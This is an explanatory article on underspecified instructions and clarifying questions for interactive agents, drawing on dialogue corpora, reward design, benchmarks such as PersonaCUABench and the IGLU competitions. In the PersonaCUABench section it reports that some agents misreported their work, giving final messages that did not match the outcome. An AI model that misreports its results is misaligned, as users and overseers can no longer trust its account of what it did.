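# Underspecified human instructions and how interactive agents learn when to ask clarifying questions

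## Complete goals in training, incomplete instructions in use

An underspecified instruction fits several outcomes, only some of which the speaker would accept. Between people, the listener usually asks a clarifying question to find out which outcome the speaker wants. Research on interactive agents studies how software agents and robots can learn to ask such questions, and when they should act without asking. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) is the plan for a competition in which agents build block structures from a person's instructions. The plan calls an agent interactive if it follows instructions correctly, asks for clarification when needed, and quickly adapts newly acquired skills.

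Suppose a person, the architect, has a structure in mind and types instructions to an agent, the builder, which places coloured blocks in a simulated world. There is a blue tower and a yellow tower. The architect, meaning the yellow one, types "put a red block on the tower". The instruction fits either tower. If the builder picks the blue one, the architect has to spot the mistake, point it out and wait while the builder moves the block. The architect would only have to type one more word if the builder asked "the blue one or the yellow one?" first.

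Incomplete instructions were already a problem for early programs. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1971, moved simulated blocks on a tabletop in response to typed English. In the sample dialogue in *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU*, a set of university notes, the user tells the program to grasp the pyramid, but the scene contains three. The program prints "I DON'T UNDERSTAND WHICH PYRAMID YOU MEAN" and does nothing. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's rules by hand, but most agents today learn their behaviour, so whether they ask depends heavily on how their developers trained them.

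### How an agent learns what to do

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts in it. The environment may be a block world, a house or a computer desktop. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen so far. For the builder, an action might be stepping forward, turning its head or placing a block. Typing a question can also be an action if the designers allow it.

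An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets. During the episode the agent receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours finishing quickly.

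Training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high total. A great deal therefore hangs on what the designers decide to count.

### Scripted tasks

The most common choice is to count completed tasks. In a scripted task, the researcher fixes the goal in advance, and a program checks whether the agent reached it. In the red block example, the researcher would choose a starting layout and a finished layout, say the yellow tower with a red block on top, and write an instruction to go with them. The agent would read the instruction and act until the episode ended. A program would then compare the final layout with the stored one and output a score.

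Murphy gives the simplest score for tasks with a goal state, a reward of 1 if the state *s* equals the goal *g* and 0 otherwise. A more generous scoring program gives partial credit for part of the structure. Both rewards are completion-only, meaning they depend only on whether, or how fully, the agent finished the task, not on the quality of its questions or the user's effort.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes six scripted tasks that DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group wrote for a simulated playroom full of toys and furniture. Three gave instructions (go to something, lift something, put one thing near another) and three asked about the colour, number or presence of objects. The group used the tasks to test agents, not to train them. A typical instruction, from *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), is "place a duck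 on top of the table".

Tasks for office software now follow the same pattern. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each task combines a user's request with conditions on the final state, for example that the calendar contains a certain event or that an email with certain words has been sent. The verifier repeats the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the simulated office and checks the conditions there.

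Researchers work this way because scripted scoring is automatic and repeatable, and a task can single out one skill, such as counting. Judgement by live users is slow. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes for each agent, or more than 180 hours of play. Participants also drifted towards easier instructions when an agent was weak, which made comparisons between agents less reliable. Live judgement is even less practical for training. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained the policy of a simulated household robot for 50 million steps, far more than people could score by hand.

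Scripts also take work to write. For a "lift" task, the DeepMind team had to decide exactly how high an object must rise and whether that height should vary with the object.

### What a scripted task assumes

The method assumes that the instruction determines the goal, which isn't true when there are two towers. The stored layout has the red block on the yellow tower, so a builder that chooses the blue tower loses marks even though it read the instruction reasonably.

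Benchmark authors, who write standard sets of test tasks, have an incentive to remove underspecified tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises them to make sure they can give a complete path from the instructions to the answer that the verifier accepts. If the sample solution relies on something the instructions neither state nor allow the agent to find out, the task is underspecified and needs repair. This is sound advice for measuring whether an agent can solve a stated problem, but it also means that the agent doesn't need to ask the user anything in a well-made task of this kind. Ramrakhya and colleagues note that most tasks in embodied AI, the field concerned with agents that have a real or simulated body, have well-defined goals.

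People are often less strict with one another than a program would be. In one recorded episode from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the researchers prompted a player to have another player lift something. The first player typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table", presumably meaning a red toy aeroplane. The second player lifted a blue keyboard that was near the table, and the researchers counted the episode as a success. A program with the aeroplane as its stored target would have recorded a failure. Whether a gap in an instruction matters depends on what the speaker would accept, which is not always clear from the words alone.

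Instructions that look complete can also be underspecified. Human players did well but not perfectly on the group's six scripted tasks, and the researchers observed that the players' sense of when a task was finished did not always match the programmed definition.

### Rewards learned from people's judgements

Researchers can train a reward model to predict what people would approve of, instead of writing the reward as a program. For chatbots, they usually show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

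Whole episodes in a simulated house are harder to compare in pairs, because no two are much alike. The DeepMind team therefore asked raters to watch recordings and mark when an agent moved towards or away from what the person had asked for. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes 5.1 million of these marks over about 365,000 episodes. The team used them to train a network to estimate how well an episode was going at each moment, and the agent's reward at each step was the change in that estimate. When a person asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow one and fell when it picked up a red one.

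A learned reward of this kind can cover requests for which nobody could write a reliable check. But it takes a lot of human labour, and the team warns that its scores are useful only for behaviour close to what the raters saw. People therefore have to annotate more recordings as the policy changes.

Both programmed and learned rewards can take an agent's questions into account or ignore them. Programmers can add a bonus for a useful question or a penalty for a needless one, while human raters may judge only the finished tower. A learned reward therefore does not automatically teach an agent to ask good questions. In the DeepMind experiment, the agent practised mainly against replayed recordings of people giving instructions, and the team acknowledged that a recording cannot react to the agent, for instance by answering a clarifying question.

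To let an agent practice asking questions, researchers generally use a user simulator, a program that answers in place of a person. It is usually a language model that has the true goal in its input. Ramrakhya and colleagues use one that has the details of the wanted object and answers yes or no. Other simulators are simpler, such as the lookup table in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents. If the agent asks about order, for example, the table's reply is to sort the list in descending order. The scripted user in *Small agents should know what their tools do* supplies missing information once, always in the same words, so that two models that ask the same question get the same answer.

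### Guess, ask, or act and accept correction

Faced with two towers, the builder can guess and treat the matter as closed, ask before acting, or put the block on one tower and let the architect object. The third option works well when a mistake is easy to undo, such as a misplaced red block, but not when it can't be undone, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that research a topic and write a long answer. It sorts their responses to incomplete requests into three groups: some agents ask a question, some state an assumption and proceed, and some show no sign of having recognised the gap. A stated assumption lets the user see how the agent interpreted the request and correct it if necessary, whereas an agent that has not recognised the gap gives no such warning.

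Murphy describes the assistance game, a theoretical setting that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed. In this game, the machine treats the person's reward function as an unknown part of the environment and infers it from the person's behaviour. When the machine is uncertain whether an action is a good idea, it has a reason to gather information, for example by asking. It has no such reason in a scripted task with a complete instruction.

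An agent can under-ask, by acting on a guess when a question was worth the interruption, or over-ask, by asking when it was not. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found both errors in language models. Without a prompt to ask, the models often committed to one reading of an incomplete query and gave a confident wrong answer. When the researchers prompted them to ask, the models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

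Asking too few questions can lower an agent's success rate. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that, when the goal itself was incomplete or ambiguous, receiving the information they requested would raise agents' average success rate by 15.3 percentage points. This estimate indicates how much an agent may lose by going without answers, but it does not measure how often agents will think to ask.

The scoring rules in *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, flag three kinds of over-asking: repeated questions, questions about things the task already states, and sets of three or more questions that bring little improvement per question. Over-asking burdens the user and also hinders the agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, found that surplus questions fill the agent's working text with irrelevant or unusable material, which cancels out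 the benefit of the extra answers.

How often an agent asks questions is not enough to judge it by, because an agent that always asked would catch every vague instruction but also ask needlessly about every clear one. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to clarify, therefore reports two figures. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially on the second figure.

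Some researchers build both errors into a single score. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions one benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises over-asking and missed requests for help alike. Ramrakhya and colleagues use a formula. In their task a person says "bring the cup" in a house with several cups, and *K* is the smallest number of questions that would identify the right one:

score = success / (1 + |relevant questions − *K*| + irrelevant questions)

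Success is 1 or 0. If one question is enough, a robot that asks it and fetches the right cup scores 1. A robot that guesses the right cup without asking scores ½, and so does one that asks the necessary question plus an irrelevant one. Any robot that fetches the wrong cup scores 0. Penalizing a missing question and an extra one equally is a choice, and a user who hates interruptions might set the penalties differently.

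### From noticing to training

Before asking a useful question, the builder has to notice that two towers fit the instruction, which may require looking around. The robot in the cup task discovers the other cups only as it moves through the house. The builder then has to decide whether to ask or act at once, weighing the harm a wrong block would do against the trouble of answering for the architect. If it asks, the question must distinguish between the towers, as "Is it the yellow tower?" does. "Can you tell me more?" leaves the architect to work out what is missing. The builder then has to act on the answer and remember it when the next instruction mentions "the tower" again.

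The policy also has to learn when to ask clarifying questions. A reward based only on the finished tower is the same whether the builder asked for the missing details or guessed them correctly.

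## What people leave out of instructions, and how people repair it

The instruction to put a red block on the tower leaves out which tower the architect means. Other instructions leave out a number, a direction or a limit, and some are impossible for the listener to carry out.

### What can be missing

Sometimes the listener cannot tell which object the speaker means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that run and maintain software systems, uses phrases such as "the old one" and "the stale config" where several objects fit the description.

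People also leave out number, colour and direction. *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) introduced the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, a collection of typed conversations between human architects and human builders that contains many examples. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) reprints some of them. One architect told the builder to "add two blocks to either side" of a yellow block, which could mean two blocks in total or four, and did not name a colour. The builder asked about the colour. Another architect wanted two orange blocks to the right of the last one, and the builder asked "how should they be oriented", since the pair could run in more than one direction. The word "right" can also be ambiguous if the two people are looking from opposite sides.

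The action itself can be unclear. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "deal with the cup", which could mean standing it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

Speakers also have preferences they don't mention. A request to book a flight may match dozens of flights, but the traveller might be happy with only three of them.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes an errand with three problems. A user asks an agent to return a shirt and buy it again in a larger size. The agent finds several shirt orders and has to ask which one the user means. It then finds that the larger size is out of stock, so the user has to choose something else. Finally, the price of the replacement has gone up. The agent could pay without asking, but the user may have assumed it would check first.

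Unstated limits of this kind are easy to overlook because the work can look finished. *AM-Bench* compared agents' results on tasks with complete instructions with their results on versions where the goal or a limit was unclear or missing. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a limit was unclear or missing, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the intended limits fell by 73.0 points. This larger drop indicates how much the agents relied on explicit limits, not that they disobeyed orders, since the scoring program enforced limits that some instructions never mentioned.

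An impossible request, like the order for an out-of-stock shirt, often rests on a false belief. In the Minecraft game, builders start with 20 blocks of each colour, and an architect who loses count may ask for a twenty-first. One builder wrote, "i'm out of red blocks". The architect has to change the plan, so more detail about where to put the block would not help. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework that ranks the abilities of agents, treats judging whether a task is possible as a more basic skill than noticing that an instruction lacks information.

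### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

An ambiguous instruction has more than one distinct reading, as when it mentions "the tower" and there are two. A vague instruction uses a word without a sharp boundary, such as "large" in "bring the large chair". An omission is a missing detail, as when the architect doesn't name a colour.

A builder can list the readings of an ambiguous instruction and offer them as choices, but an omission may leave too many possibilities to list. In one *AM-Bench* task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version is for a suitable summary of the file, and the incomplete version names the file but not what to produce. On average, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether the gap concerned the goal, the background information or the limits.

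Terminology varies between researchers. *LHAW* uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information, and "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid answers. In practice, the two can overlap. If the architect in a game with six colours leaves out the colour, the instruction lacks information and also has six possible readings. Vagueness is often harmless. If a room has one armchair and one child's chair, "the large chair" is clear enough.

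Whether an instruction is clear therefore depends on the scene as well as the words. "Put a red block on the tower" is clear if there is only one tower. Ding and colleagues built the Ambi3D dataset around this idea, pairing 22,081 instructions with 703 real indoor scenes. Some of the instructions are meant to sound ambiguous even though the scene makes them clear. For example, "the chair by the window" is clear in a room full of chairs if only one of them is by the window.

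Ambi3D includes only instructions that all three annotators labelled the same way. This makes the labels reliable but excludes borderline cases, which an agent would also have to handle. About 46% of the ambiguous instructions don't specify which of several objects of the same kind is meant. That share reflects the dataset's design more than everyday speech, since a language model wrote many of the instructions to fit each type of ambiguity.

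Instructions also depend on what has just happened. Architects in the Minecraft corpus wrote things like "one right from the last thing you built", which a builder can follow only if they remember the last move.

### Why speakers leave things out

Speakers leave out much of what the listener already knows. Psychologists use the term "common ground" for the knowledge that two people share and know they share. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. The phrase works only if both come to believe that this is what he means.

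The philosopher Paul Grice treated brevity as part of cooperation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. If there is only one tower and an architect calls it "the yellow tower", the unneeded adjective may lead the builder to look for a second tower.

This does not explain why speakers also leave out things that the listener needs. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, under which two people try to minimise their combined work from the first mention of something until both accept that the listener has understood. A speaker who is short of time, or who doesn't know what the listener will recognise, can offer a rough description and let the listener ask for more.

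Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied eight pairs of Stanford students, with a screen between the two partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures, and one partner, the director, had to get the other to put the cards in a particular order. The pairs did this six times, with a new order each time. In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words per figure, and the listener asked for more description at least once in 36% of placements. By the sixth round, directors averaged 8 words per figure, and listeners asked for more description in 3% of placements. One director began by describing a person ice skating with two arms out in front and ended with "the ice skater". The error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%.

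Speakers shorten their descriptions less when the listener can't respond. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier research that found this in people who repeatedly described the same figures into a tape recorder. If a user expects an agent to behave like a human partner and gives it a short instruction, but the agent can't ask questions, nobody supplies the missing information.

Counting words gives a rough idea of when a short request pays off. Adding "yellow" costs the architect one word. If the architect leaves it out and the builder asks "the blue one or the yellow one?", the question and the answer cost eight words between them. Leaving the word out therefore saves effort only if the builder needs to ask less than one time in eight. In general, let *f* be the cost of a full instruction, *s* the cost of a short one, *r* the cost of a question and its answer, and *p* the chance that the listener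 needs to ask. The short instruction is cheaper on average when:

*s* + *p* × *r* < *f*

If two towers are in plain view, the architect should probably say which one they mean. For an odd shape that takes 40 words to describe in full, a short description may be better, especially if the builder might recognise the shape from five words. The formula assumes that the builder asks whenever necessary. If the builder guesses instead, the formula must also include the effort of undoing a wrong guess.

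Asking can be awkward, too. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners who reject a description risk offending the speaker or looking incompetent, so they may pretend to understand and hope the meaning becomes clear later. How much listeners need to understand also depends on the purpose of the conversation. A guest who needs to find the house will listen to an address more carefully than a stranger making small talk at a party.

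### How often people ask

Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001), in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, counted clarification requests in transcripts of spoken English from the British National Corpus. They took 200 speaker turns from each of 59 transcripts, about 150,000 words, and one expert marked the requests. These made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday conversation, and just under 3% when the researchers included settings such as lessons and business meetings. About 35% of the requests were about which words the speaker had used, like "What did you say?", a problem that hardly arises with typed instructions.

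*Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) covers only questions from listeners who had understood the words but still could not act on them with enough confidence. The data come from CoDraw, a collection of 9,993 games in which a teller describes a clip-art scene and a drawer tries to recreate it without seeing it. The players take turns typing messages of up to 140 characters, and the teller may look at the drawing once.

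They found 8,807 of these questions, or 11.36% of the drawers' messages. Drawers often asked about the size, position and orientation of a piece, and about the boy's or girl's facial expression or pose. Two annotators agreed closely about which messages counted as clarification requests. In 59.45% of games there were no such questions, while in the rest they made up 24.36% of the drawers' messages. *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (2023), by the same researchers, adds annotations that link the questions to the objects and actions in the game.

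The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus is smaller, but its conversations are longer. Forty student volunteers played 509 games, which lasted 8.55 minutes on average, and exchanged 15,926 messages. The target structures had between 6 and 68 blocks. The architect could watch the builder but not place blocks. In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted all 4,904 builder messages into eight types. Of these, 914 (18.64%) asked about an instruction, for example "What color?", and 252 (5.14%) asked about the task as a whole, for example "What are we building?" Another 1,021 (20.82%) asked the architect to check work already done, as in "Is this the cross you wanted?"

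The rates are not directly comparable because Purver and colleagues counted requests as a share of everyone's sentences, while the other two studies counted them as a share of the instruction follower's messages. The 914 questions about instructions in the Minecraft corpus make up about 6% of all its messages, which is much closer to the figure for everyday talk. The rate also depends on what counts as a clarification question. Madureira and Schlangen mention an earlier labelling of the same corpus that put clarification questions at 26.36%.

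Builders asked the architect to check their work slightly more often than they asked about instructions. Placing a few blocks and asking "like that?" takes little effort when the architect is watching and the blocks are easy to remove. Madge and colleagues found something similar in 100 of the games, in which experts had marked words with more than one possible referent. Only one of these ambiguities was near the subject of a later clarification question. Many were harmless, such as the "that" in "that's perfect". But in one game the builder guessed wrongly which block the architect meant by "the previous one". The architect objected, and the builder redid the work before asking "like that?"

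### What the rates mean for agents

People who want to finish a task together ask questions even when nobody tells them to, and the Minecraft and CoDraw games show which details they ask about. An agent that can't ask questions can't do something human builders do regularly. But how often people ask shouldn't be a target for agents, since an agent could match that rate and still ask at the wrong moments.

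How often people ask clarifying questions depends on how complete the instructions are, how serious a mistake would be and how willing the players are to interrupt. CoDraw players could reverse any move, and the teller could look at the drawing, which gave them a chance to fix errors late in the game. Madureira and Schlangen had no record of who played which game, so they could not tell whether the games without questions needed none or had drawers who were reluctant to ask. The IGLU researchers collected their questions from people who followed instructions written earlier by someone else, with no live exchange between the two.

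The questions in CoDraw may have helped. In games with at least one request, the drawing's score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by an average of 0.53 in the round after a request and by 0.44 in other rounds. The answers may not have caused the larger gain, because drawers may have asked more when much of the scene was still missing and the score had more room to rise.

People also disagree about when to ask. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reports a small pilot study in which three annotators read 90 moments from CoDraw games and decided what to do next. The original drawers had asked a question in half of these cases, while the annotators chose to ask in anywhere from 36% to 85%. The annotators' agreement score was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and it fell to 0.02 when the original drawers' decisions were included. They might have agreed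 more if they had been playing the game rather than reading other people's conversations.

This makes it hard to teach an agent when to ask by having it copy people. Madureira and Schlangen's 2023 model predicted when CoDraw drawers would ask with an average precision of 0.35, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.11. The same kind of model scored 0.99 at recognising questions that drawers had already typed.

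In the pilot study, Madureira and Schlangen distinguish the clarification potential of an instruction, meaning all the questions a listener could ask about it, from the clarification need of a particular listener. A transcript records only the questions one listener chose to ask. An agent may need to ask more questions than a person would because it shares less common ground with the user, or fewer because it can look up the answers. They suggest showing annotators several possible questions at each point in a game and having them mark every acceptable one.

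## How agents that do well on complete instructions fare with ordinary requests

Most benchmarks test agents on complete instructions, so an agent with a high score may not cope with the looser requests people make. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind compared its playroom agents' automatic scores with people's judgements of the same agents. A benchmark published in October 2026 tests this more directly by giving agents the same tasks both as complete instructions and in the words of simulated users.

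### Scripted scores and human judgement in the playroom

The six scripted tasks in the playroom had exact pass rules. In the "go" task, the agent had 30 seconds to come within a metre of its target. In the "lift" task, it had to raise the right kind of object above one metre, and it scored zero if it picked up anything else first. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, people who played under these rules without feedback averaged 0.65 to 0.93, depending on the task. Yet when people gave one another instructions in their own words, raters watching the recordings judged more than 90% of the episodes successful.

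Despite this mismatch, scripted scores indicated fairly well how human raters would judge the early agents. The best agent's scripted score averaged 0.57 across the six tasks, and raters judged it successful in 57% of episodes with replayed instructions and 59% of episodes with a live person. The team expected scripted scores to match human judgement less closely as tasks became more complex.

In 2022 the team compared scripted scores with live judgement across a larger set of agents. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two, where 1 means that both put the agents in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Scripted scores could identify a bad agent but were too noisy to rank the good ones. One reason is that a handful of tasks covers few of the things people ask for. An agent that moves objects well but can't speak might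 score highly on a moving task, yet it couldn't answer a person's question.

The team instead replayed a recorded interaction up to a point where the person had given an instruction, let the agent take over, and had people mark the result as a success or a failure. These judgements correlated with live judgement at 0.81 and took less than a sixth of the human time. But as in the team's training with replayed recordings, nobody answered the agent's questions. Some raters also marked episodes down when the player typed something unnecessary in the chat.

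In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the DeepMind team also trained an agent on the scripted rewards. It did well on the six scripted tasks but poorly when people judged it on 162 scenarios from real interactions. The agent that learned from people's marks of progress did much better. In live play it succeeded in 89% of interactions, which was 93% of the human rate.

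The team's explanation is that the agent with scripted rewards could not handle the variety of human requests. But the 162 scenarios came from sessions in which people tried to find instructions an agent would struggle with, so they were probably harder as well as more varied. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from missing information.

The same project's guidelines for raters gave the example of a player who hears "Put the ball in the box" and replies "The white or the red one?" Raters were to mark this clarifying question as progress. An earlier agent that learned by copying recordings of people already asked some clarifying questions, as *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* notes. That agent succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who weren't trying to trip it up.

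### The same tasks in different words

Measuring the effect of wording requires keeping the task the same, which *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does for agents that operate a web browser. It takes 74 tasks with complete instructions from two existing benchmarks. In 38 of them, the agent gathers information from live websites, and a language model judges what share of the requirements the agent met. In the other 36, the agent performs an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, on a replica of a real site, and a program scores the final state of the site as 1 or 0.

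The researchers then created 44 personas, four for each of 11 subject areas such as travel and health: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a "practical" user with a deadline. Each persona's profile lists 37 attributes, including income, patience and familiarity with technology. One language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all the personas. The researchers gave it the profile and the complete instruction and told it to ask for help as that person would, leaving out anything the person would not think to mention. It could also add its own conditions. The agent saw only the resulting request and could ask up to five questions, which the same model answered.

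Nine models each attempted every task five times, once with the original instruction and once for each of the four personas in its subject area, for a total of 3,330 runs. Mean task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the personas' requests, a drop of 36%. Every model did worse, with losses ranging from 28% for Grok 4.6 to 45% for MiniMax M3. Among the personas, completion was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults', at 0.402. The personas were simulated, so these differences are not evidence about real older people.

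The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the second-highest score on the original instructions, at 0.734, but came seventh on older adults' requests, at 0.360. Someone who chose an agent by its score on complete instructions could easily pick the wrong one for an older adult.

### Where the points were lost

The model scored lower in 1,230 of the 2,664 persona runs (46%) than it had on the same task with the original instruction. Li and colleagues attributed each of these lower scores to one main cause.

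| Main cause | Share of the 1,230 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user had stated but still got at least one requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements that the user never mentioned | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step without such a request | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored a requirement that the user had stated | 2.1% |

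Omitted details therefore account for only part of the loss. In most of these runs, the user had stated the requirement the agent missed, so asking about missing details would not have been enough. In one example, a practical user persona wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. This met three of the four requirements, but the persona rated it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options.

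The 17.1% figure probably understates the effect of omission, because a run that missed both a stated and an unstated requirement counts in the first row of the table. On information tasks, 45.7% of the losing runs missed at least one requirement that the user never mentioned, about twice the 23.3% that missed only such requirements. The first row may also include misunderstandings. An agent that misreads a vague statement and acts on it has still "acted on" the requirement, even though a question might have prevented the mistake.

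The labels are also uncertain. Two people checked the language model's judgements on 22 of the tasks. They agreed with it fairly well on whether the agent had met a requirement, with scores of 0.72 and 0.75, where 0 means chance agreement. They agreed with it less on whether the user had raised the requirement, with scores of 0.47 and 0.20. That second judgement separates the first two rows of the table.

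Chance also accounts for some of the lower scores. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, and its behaviour varies from run to run, so some runs would have scored lower than the first attempt even if the agent had received the original instruction again. This variation affects the list of causes more than the average drop, because lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel out in an average.

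Some omissions do not harm the user. In a health task, the complete instruction named three businesses, but the older persona asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym. The persona was satisfied, but the run failed every requirement on the list because the stored goal was narrower than what this user would accept.

The scoring also penalizes agents for stopping when users asked them to. An older persona wanted to hire a freelancer and told the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent drafted an offer for $1,800, left it unsent and said so. The scoring program checked for a sent offer, so it gave a score of 0. Requests of this kind account for 20.2% of the losses on experts' requests, but only 3.5% on young adults'. On older adults' requests, 22.9% of the losses involved only requirements that the persona never mentioned, compared with 6.2% on experts'.

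Asking users whether they are satisfied does not reliably show whether an agent succeeded. The simulator, rating each result in character, gave the top rating after 62.7% of fully successful runs with personas' requests and 84.1% of those with original instructions. But in 56% of the failed persona runs on action tasks, the persona at first believed that the agent had done the job. That share fell to 27% once the persona saw what had changed on the site. Some agents had misreported their work, with final messages that did not match the outcome in 45% of the losing runs on information tasks and 26% of those on action tasks.

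### Which agents asked, and what they asked about

Users left out more on information tasks than on action tasks, but the agents rarely asked questions on the information tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of persona runs on these tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%. No other agent asked in more than 5% of these runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked.

Questions were more common on action tasks, where GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of persona runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%. Many of these questions were requests for approval. Agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review something first, but in only 16% of runs where the user simply told them to act.

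The nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Not all of the questions about stated requirements were unnecessary, because some users had asked the agent to check with them.

Models that asked more clarifying questions did not have smaller drops in performance. Grok 4.6 had the smallest drop, although it asked in 1.3% of persona runs on information tasks and 2.8% on action tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked most often, and its performance fell by 36%, the same as the average. This comparison can't settle whether questions help, because the models differ in many other ways. Agents also tended to ask on tasks that were difficult even with complete instructions.

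### Making an agent ask

To test more directly the effect of asking questions, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra on all 370 requests and required it to ask at least one question before acting. The share of persona runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, and the agent took about nine more steps per run. Mean completion on personas' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be due to chance.

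The extra questions did not bring out the missing information, since requiring an agent to ask something does not help it work out what it needs to know. By the end of the information tasks, the personas had stated 75.7% of the requirements in the original runs and 74.0% in the runs where the agent had to ask.

On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of the 36 tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. In each of the five new failures, the simulator had answered with a condition that was not in the instruction, such as wanting to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed that condition and submitted nothing.

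The simulator often made up details in the main experiment too. When answering as a persona, it added something not in the task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent passed without asking anything when it was given the original instruction.

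A real person may also think of a new condition when an agent asks a question. That changes the goal, and an agent that respects the change has acted correctly, even though it will fail a check written for the old goal. The result for GPT-6 Astra is therefore good evidence against requiring agents to ask questions, at least for this model and this simulator, but weak evidence against asking in general. The gain that *AM-Bench* estimated was for agents that received the information they requested, and agents here often did not.

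Li and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, keeping the opening requests the same. Completion fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise could be chance. With the profile, the agent wrote longer answers for experts, who were more satisfied, and shorter ones for older adults. But the shorter answers met fewer requirements, and completion on older adults' information tasks fell by 0.070. A profile that describes a user as retired and careful with money does not show which details are missing from a particular request.

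Asking about a missing requirement often didn't help agents meet it. When agents asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). With the original instructions, agents met the same requirements 61% of the time.

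## The IGLU competitions and the building task

IGLU, short for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment, was a pair of competitions meant to encourage research on agents that can ask questions while they work. Researchers from Microsoft, the University of Amsterdam, Facebook AI and other institutions organised them for the 2021 and 2022 meetings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. "Grounded" language refers to things the agent can see and change, in this case coloured blocks. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU*, set the goal of building an interactive agent that can follow instructions, ask questions and adapt.

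Neither competition tested these three abilities together. The builders that teams entered could not ask questions, and the separate 2022 contest on clarifying questions involved no building. The building results still matter for the study of questions, because a builder gains little from an answer it can't act on.

### The builder's world

The organisers took the roles of architect and builder from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, along with the builder's stock of blocks in six colours. Only the architect sees the target structure. The building zone is 11 cells long, 11 wide and 9 high.

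In the 2022 version, the builder saw a small picture of the scene from its own position, a compass reading and a count of its remaining blocks. It could step in four directions, jump, turn its head, choose a colour, and place or break a block. It could also end the episode when it judged the work finished, but it had no action for sending the architect a message.

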